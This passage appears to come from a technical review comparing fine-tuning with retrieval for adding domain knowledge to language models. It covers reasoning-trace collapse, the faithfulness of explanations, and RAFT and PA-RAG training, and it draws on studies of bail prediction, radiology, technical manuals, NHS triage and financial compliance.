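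Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on past bail cases, with the decision y first and the court's reason e after it. Training raises

log P(y | x) + log P(e | x, y)

where x is the facts of the case. The model can raise P(y | x) with any pattern that predicts the decision, such as the lack of an earlier conviction. It can raise P(e | x, y) by learning what courts usually write after such a decision. This should make the reason agree with the decision, because the two always agree in the training data. But nothing in the sum makes the decision depend on the facts that the reason names. If the reason comes first, the model has it in context when it decides, but it can still ignore it.

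In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) found that adding explanations to the training data made a model more accurate, but this gain doesn't show that the model uses the reasons. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and relevance, which is not a specialist subject. Larger models had supplied the ratings and explanations. Training on both beat training on ratings alone in all 18 combinations of data set and quality rated. On 500 conversations that people had rated for naturalness, for example, explanations cut the mean squared error from 0.0175 to 0.0117.

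The researchers then replaced the explanations in the training data with random words:

- Words from the original explanations, in random order, still mostly gave better results than ratings alone.
- Words from explanations of the same rating worked better than words from all the explanations.
- Random words from a dictionary helped little, and on some data sets did slight harm.
- The original explanations worked best.

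Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra words act as noise that keeps the model from overfitting, or learning its training examples too closely. That can't be the whole explanation, because dictionary words should then have helped as much. The words of an explanation probably carry information about the rating, so words like "robotic" and "repetitive" act as additional labels for a low score. The original explanations did better still, so their order and meaning also matter, but part of the gain in accuracy comes from text that contains no reasoning.

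Noro found something similar with examples in the prompt. When the audit examples contained only their nouns in random order, Qwen's specificity score fell only from 4.74 to 4.66. Matching the risks with the wrong responses did no harm. The examples seem to have helped mainly by supplying the right terms.

### Losing the reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write out their working in a separate passage, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) found in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* that ordinary fine-tuning can quickly make them stop writing one. They trained four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3 8B, on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no separate trace. During training they repeatedly tested the models on chemistry, mathematics and programming, and counted a trace as valid if it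 was complete, not empty and separate from the answer.

Valid traces became much rarer, while accuracy held up better. In several settings the models were still accurate whenever they wrote a valid trace, so they had not become worse at reasoning and simply did it less often. An invented example shows how accuracy can hide this. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time when it writes a valid trace and 65 per cent when it doesn't. If fine-tuning cuts valid traces from 95 to 20 per cent of responses, accuracy goes from

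0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 65 = 79 per cent

to

0.20 × 80 + 0.80 × 65 = 68 per cent

The model has nearly stopped reasoning, but its accuracy has dropped by only 11 points.

This happens because the training examples contain no reasoning trace. Their reasoning section is empty or missing, and the model learns to reproduce that. Twist and colleagues found that leaving this part of the text out of the loss preserved much of the reasoning without hurting accuracy much. A model trained without traces may still give reasons in its final answer, as in the chemistry examples, but it writes less of the working that researchers can edit to test whether the answer depends on it. Twist and colleagues also point out that a valid trace need not be correct or faithful.

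### Facts learned without reasoning

Some developers deliberately leave the reasoning section empty in training examples. In *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 32 and 235 billion parameters on insurance at the Chinese company Ant Group. They taught facts from textbooks and regulations using questions and answers with an empty reasoning section, which improved accuracy on theory tests by 3.11 per cent. They taught actuarial calculations, such as pricing a policy, using worked steps in a standard order, which gave a gain of 10.8 per cent.

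The contrast makes sense, because a calculation needs intermediate results while a definition has to be recalled. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that reasoning helps models recall stored facts. The insurance training may have taught each fact in much the same question form as the tests, which would leave reasoning little to add. If so, the model answers such questions by recall and composes any explanation afterwards.

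The same company's training also rewarded the models for keeping to supplied documents, which is groundedness, though Zhu and colleagues call it faithfulness. Because a model can earn this reward by copying the document word for word, they also rewarded concise expression and penalised mechanical copying. For claims and policy questions, they trained the models to cite the clause behind each judgment, which should make answers easier to check.

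### Evidence on faithfulness

Twist and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning weakened models' reasoning and affected the faithfulness of their step-by-step explanations. Chen's and Zhou's studies provide the strongest evidence that training on explanations improves the ones a model gives, but neither study tested faithfulness directly.

The experiment with altered hospital notes comes closest to answering this question. The original models recognised at most 5.7 per cent of the cases in which researchers had removed evidence from the note, compared with 59 to 66 per cent after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models' F1 scores, which also count false alarms, were 64 to 71 per cent, so they probably flagged a fifth to a quarter of the complete notes as well. Their judgment of certainty therefore seems to depend partly on the evidence in the note, as their explanations imply.

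A model trained on thousands of edited notes might also learn to detect uncertainty from signs of the editing, such as a gap where a test result would normally be. The models were much worse at explaining the uncertainty than at detecting it, and were often right that evidence was missing but wrong about which evidence. After training, their explanations of what was missing were correct only 21 to 25 per cent of the time, up from about 2 per cent before.

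## What happens when fine-tuning and prompt knowledge are combined?

Combining fine-tuning with domain text in the prompt sometimes works better than either alone. In an experiment on Indian bail decisions, adding statutes to the prompt raised one fine-tuned model's accuracy by six points and lowered another's by six. The combination works better when the training examples include retrieved passages, some of them irrelevant, which trains the model to use them selectively.

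### Six set-ups for predicting bail

Srivastava and colleagues started with 150,430 bail judgments from five Indian High Courts. They used phi-4, a compact Microsoft model, to turn each judgment into a structured record of the applicant's age, health and criminal history, the statutes involved, the incident and both sides' arguments. They then had phi-4 predict the outcome from a record and give reasons.

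They compared three versions of phi-4: the original, one with QLoRA training on past cases, and one with the same training plus the text of the statutes that applied to each case. Each version answered with and without retrieved statutes in its prompt. The last four columns of the table show how closely the model's reasons match reference reasons. Three measure word overlap, and BERTScore measures similarity of meaning.

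| Training | Statutes in prompt | Accuracy | F1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| None | Yes | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Cases | No | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cases | Yes | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Cases and statutes | No | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
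| Cases and statutes | Yes | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Training made by far the largest difference. Without statutes in the prompt, accuracy rose from 47 per cent to 65 per cent after training on cases, and to 79 per cent after training on both cases and statutes.

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that retrieving statutes helps only a fine-tuned model. The scores support the claim that statutes don't help the original model, which did worse on every measure with them. The evidence that statutes help a fine-tuned model is weaker, because F1 rose by three points for both trained versions but accuracy rose for one and fell for the other. The researchers suggest that the statutes may be redundant or distracting for a model that has already learned them.

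Adding statutes to the prompt didn't improve the reasons in any version. Overlap scores for the reasons fell in all 12 comparisons in the table, by 0.01 to 0.04, and scores for the proposed bail conditions fell in all nine. These small drops may mean little, because overlap scores are poor evidence of quality. The researchers describe a method for having GPT-4o mini grade the reasons, but they report no such grades for the six set-ups.

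Only the version trained on statutes and tested without them was more accurate than a program that always predicted "grant" would be. The courts granted 76.7 per cent of regular bail applications and 72.9 per cent of anticipatory ones, which people file before an arrest. These two types made up 99 per cent of the data, so the program would be right about 74 per cent of the time on the same mixture. Part of the gain from training may simply be that the model learned how often courts grant bail.

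F1 gives a better idea of what else the models learned. The F1 scores seem to be averages over the possible outcomes, because some are lower than both precision and recall, which is impossible for a single outcome. With two outcomes, always predicting "grant" would give an average F1 of about 0.43. The version trained only on cases barely beats this, at 0.45. The version trained on statutes reaches 0.55 without statutes in the prompt and 0.58 with them.

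Srivastava and colleagues describe two test sets, one of 15,043 cases and one of 100 cases that three legal experts annotated, but do not state which produced the scores. A six-point difference could easily be chance on the smaller set, where it amounts to six cases, but not on the larger one.

The data limit what the experiment can show about real bail hearings. The records came from finished judgments, so a judge's account of the arguments may already have hinted at the outcome. The statutes came from collections that included the old code of criminal procedure, so the experiment can't show whether a new rule in the prompt, such as the one-third threshold, would override what a model had learned from older cases.

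### Retrieval for clinically tuned radiology models

The models that Wind and colleagues tested on radiology questions included four with medical training, a small and a large version each of MedGemma and Med42. These four averaged 67 per cent accuracy both without retrieval and with an ordinary single search (p = 0.70). With the multi-step search, they averaged 75 per cent (p = 0.001).

The study also tested general models of the same sizes, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, which allows a version of the two-by-two comparison. The pairing is only approximate for Med42, because it is based on an earlier Llama 3. These averages, in per cent, combine the correct answers for each group of four.

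| | No retrieval | Single search | Multi-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four general models | 62.5 | 63.9 | 71.4 |
| Four medical models | 66.6 | 67.3 | 75.2 |

The multi-step search added 8.9 points to the general models' scores and 8.7 to the medical models', and medical training added about four points with or without the search. The two gains added up almost exactly, which supports the researchers' view that retrieval and fine-tuning have complementary strengths. The benefit of the search varied between individual pairs of models, however. It helped the small Gemma more than the small MedGemma (16 extra correct answers against 11), but the small Llama less than the small Med42 (3 against 8).

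A radiologist with seven years' experience answered 51 per cent of the questions correctly without help and 68 per cent with the evidence reports from the multi-step search.

On a second set of 65 board exam questions, the medical models' gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The method also increased the average time per question from 54 to 324 seconds across all models, and from 1.4 to 108 seconds for the small Med42.

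### How to train a model to use passages

The radiology models had learned medicine, but the researchers did not train them on reading search results. Retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, or RAFT, does this directly. In the version described by *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), each training example contains a question q, a relevant document d\* and several distractors, which are documents that don't help to answer it. The model learns to write reasoning r that quotes the relevant document, followed by the answer a. Training raises

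log P(r, a | q, d\*, d₁ … dₖ₋₁)

where d₁ to dₖ₋₁ are the distractors. Because the passage containing the answer is in the prompt, the model can raise this probability by finding and using it, without memorising it.

*RAGShaper* (2026) reports that removing the distractors from an agent's training lowered its average score for exactly matching the right answer from 48.8 to 33.8. In *Domain-Specific Data Generation Framework for RAG Adaptation* (2025), a small Qwen model trained without distractors also did much worse than one trained with them when its search returned irrelevant text.

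Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation*, added several steps to RAFT. Their method, PA-RAG, aims to put a set of documents in the weights and also teach the model to read them in the prompt. It prepares the training data as follows:

1. A large model reads each document and writes questions and answers that cover it.
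2. For each question, it writes up to five correct answers in different styles, such as a list, a summary or sentences taken from the text.
3. The program pairs each answer at random with either a relevant passage among distractors or distractors alone.
4. It adds a domain marker to every question, such as "This query is with reference to IBM Redbooks".
5. It mixes in general questions on mathematics, code, writing and other subjects, with answers that the original model wrote before training. This is called replay, and its purpose is to preserve general skills.

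The several wordings are there to stop the model from learning one fixed form of words for each answer. They also expose the model to both good and bad searches for the same question. If 40 per cent of the pairs get only distractors, a question with five answers will appear with both kinds of context

1 − 0.4⁵ − 0.6⁵ = 91 per cent

of the time.

This variety is useful because a model can otherwise learn to rely on retrieved passages for some parts of the material and on memory for others. In one test, training questions on chapters 4 and 5 of a manual always came with a relevant passage, and questions on chapters 1 to 3 never did. When the search later failed on chapters 4 and 5, the model's answers contained 68.1 per cent of the words in the reference answers, compared with 75.0 per cent after PA-RAG training. On chapters 1 to 3, the model made less use of good passages, scoring 76.0 per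 cent compared with 79.9 per cent after PA-RAG training.

### Results on two technical manuals

Bhushan and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B with two IBM manuals published in 2024, after the model's training. The search returned five passages from a collection of 34 documents. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama 3.3 70B judged correct. A search counts as a hit if it returned at least one passage from the right chapter.

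| Set-up | Manual 1 | Manual 1, search hit | Manual 1, search missed | Manual 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with passages | 79.3 | 94.1 | 56.4 | 67.5 |
| Trained without passages, tested without | 83.3 | 84.1 | 81.9 | 71.5 |
| Trained without passages, tested with | 82.7 | 84.8 | 79.5 | 66.3 |
| RAFT, tested with passages | 84.0 | 87.6 | 78.4 | 77.2 |
| PA-RAG, tested with passages | 93.6 | 96.1 | 89.8 | 85.7 |

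The original model answered well from good passages but had little knowledge of its own to use when the search failed. After training on questions and answers without passages, the model could answer from its weights, but it did nine points worse than the original when the search succeeded.

Adding retrieval to a model trained this way lowered its score on both manuals. The same happened with two Llama 2 models, one of which fell from 69.0 to 55.9 per cent on the second manual. A likely reason is that training without passages teaches a model to answer from memory. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites evidence that this reliance grows when a model trains mostly on answers it could already give.

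PA-RAG scored highest in every column, and most of its advantage came from the several wordings. Without them, its score on the first manual fell from 93.6 to 84.6 per cent, about the same as ordinary RAFT. Removing the domain marker or the replay questions made no clear difference to the judged answers, but replay did protect general ability. The model initially averaged 56.4 on four general tests. That average fell by 1.2 points with PA-RAG, 3.1 points with PA-RAG without replay, and 5.4 points with RAFT.

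The scores probably overstate how well the methods that store knowledge in the weights perform. One model wrote all the questions in several passes over the same text, and the researchers then split them at random into training and test sets, so some test questions may closely resemble training ones. The researchers also did not test PA-RAG without retrieved passages, so the study doesn't show how much the passages added to what was already in the weights.

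### What training with passages costs

A model that always has helpful passages during training may learn fewer facts. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3 models of five sizes on exam questions in law, health, economics and psychology. Each question came with eight one-sentence documents, which either supported the right answer or dealt with another subject. They then tested the models with supporting documents, with none, and with documents written to steer them to a wrong answer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters.

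| Training | Supporting documents | No documents | Misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 63.5 | 36.9 |
| Questions and answers only | 86.6 | 64.1 | 43.4 |
| With irrelevant documents | 86.3 | 64.7 | 43.0 |
| With supporting documents | 89.8 | 58.4 | 28.5 |

Training with supporting documents made the model better at using good text, but worse without text and much easier to mislead. The effect was strongest in law, where accuracy with misleading documents was 4.4 per cent, compared with 21.3 per cent after training on questions alone.

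Let s be the share of prompts with supporting text, and suppose the rest are misleading. Training with supporting documents gives a higher score than training on questions alone only if

3.2s > 14.9(1 − s)

so s has to be above 82 per cent. If the other prompts contain no documents instead of misleading ones, the threshold is 64 per cent. Real search errors are rarely designed to mislead, so the true threshold may be lower than the first figure. The experiment also had no training examples in which the text was wrong, which is the situation that distractors and failed searches in RAFT and PA-RAG prepare a model for.

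The researchers traced the change partly to which layers they trained. Attention layers, which pass information between tokens, rely more on the prompt, while feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, hold more of the stored knowledge. A four-billion-parameter model scored 2.2 points higher with supporting documents, and 12 points lower with misleading ones, when they trained only its attention layers than when they trained only its feed-forward layers.

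### Small models that reason over retrieved pages

Some developers accept this tradeoff and keep the facts entirely in the prompt. *RARE* (2025) puts retrieved text in the training prompts but excludes it from the loss, so the model is trained to reason with the text but not to reproduce it. The paper reports accuracy up to about 20 per cent higher than GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 with retrieval.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Lean Language Models*, Chan, Nanni and colleagues (2025) used the public health pages of Britain's National Health Service. GPT-4o wrote patients' descriptions of their symptoms, and a search returned summaries of the five best-matching pages out of 989. DeepSeek-R1 then reasoned from these summaries to name the condition and choose between self-care, urgent primary care and emergency care. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 2,000 such examples and tested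 them on 1,000 others.

| Set-up | Right condition (%) | Right next step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B alone | 38 | 46 |
| Qwen 32B with pages | 54 | 50 |
| Qwen 32B with pages, fine-tuned | 56 | 51 |
| Qwen 1.5B with pages, fine-tuned | 53 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with pages | 56 | 51 |

For the 32B model, nearly all the gain came from the pages, because it could already interpret them. The 1.5B and 3B models, which had used the same pages poorly, gained much more from training. After training, the 1.5B model was almost as good as the original 32B model with the same pages.

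The kind of reasoning in the training data also mattered. A 32B model trained on general reasoning examples reached only 49 per cent on conditions with the same pages, below the original Qwen. Further gains would also need a better search, which returned the right page for only 76 per cent of patients. The researchers treat that figure as the upper limit on accuracy. The fine-tuned 32B model fell 20 points short of it because of errors on patients whose page it had. It scored the same as its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, whose mistakes are part of the training data.

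### Gains that stay within one rulebook

Training with passages can also teach habits specific to one set of documents. Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied RAFT to the financial rulebooks of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, using only 150 to 200 training examples written by GPT-4o mini. They scored answers against the retrieved passages with

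score = (E − C + O + 1) / 3

where E measures how well the passages support the answer, C how far they contradict it, and O is the share of the obligations in the passages that the answer covers.

RAFT raised the scores of all three models that the researchers managed to adapt. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, went from 0.668 to 0.725, mostly by covering more obligations. Three worked examples in the prompt, without any training, also gave Qwen 0.725, but the other two models did worse with the examples, so training was more dependable. On Australian case law, two of the three adapted models scored lower than their originals. One covered only 1.3 per cent of the obligations because it still wrote the short answers that suited the rulebooks.

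The score is also a poor measure of groundedness. The original Qwen scored 0.657 without passages, only 0.011 less than with them, although its answers cited nothing and misstated obligations. A vague answer can score well because it contradicts little and usually resembles some sentence in the rulebook.

The Abu Dhabi study trains models to say that the documents are not enough to answer the question when the search fails, while IBM's PA-RAG trains a model to answer from its weights. Answering from the weights produces more correct answers, but nothing in the prompt supports them. A compliance officer who must trace each answer to a rule would probably prefer a model that declines to answer.

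### When the routes overlap and when they complement each other

Fine-tuning and prompt knowledge are redundant when they supply the same facts. Bhushan and colleagues found no gain from PA-RAG on 50 questions about Wikipedia articles, whose content Mistral had probably seen in pretraining. The bail experiment may be another example. Adding statutes to the prompt raised accuracy when the model had trained only on cases, but lowered it when the model had also trained on the statutes. In Buskila's exam test, passages did not significantly improve MedGemma's results, but this could be due to either overlap or poor passages.

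Training a model on material that it can also search for can still be useful, because the model can answer from its weights when a search fails, as PA-RAG did on the first manual.

Fine-tuning and prompt knowledge complement each other when fine-tuning supplies a skill and the prompt supplies the facts. A model that can't pick the relevant page out of five gains from fine-tuning, as the small NHS models did. Once it can, improving the search helps more than further fine-tuning. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) cites a 2024 study of agricultural questions in which the combination also did best. The hybrid systems in the Mayo Clinic review are weaker evidence, because many of them combined other methods.

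A model can learn from past bail orders how courts weigh the facts. In the data of Srivastava and colleagues, applicants without a criminal record got bail 74.6 per cent of the time, and those with one 50.8 per cent. No statute contains these rates, and they probably change slowly. The threshold for release, however, is exact and a legislature can change it overnight, so it belongs in the prompt.

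The prompt and the weights conflict when the law changes. A model trained on older orders then has to use the threshold in the prompt and rely on its training for everything else. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* describes encouraging this by training on examples whose supplied text contradicts what the model has already learned. For bail, a developer could take old cases, change the threshold in the statute's text, and update the decisions to match.
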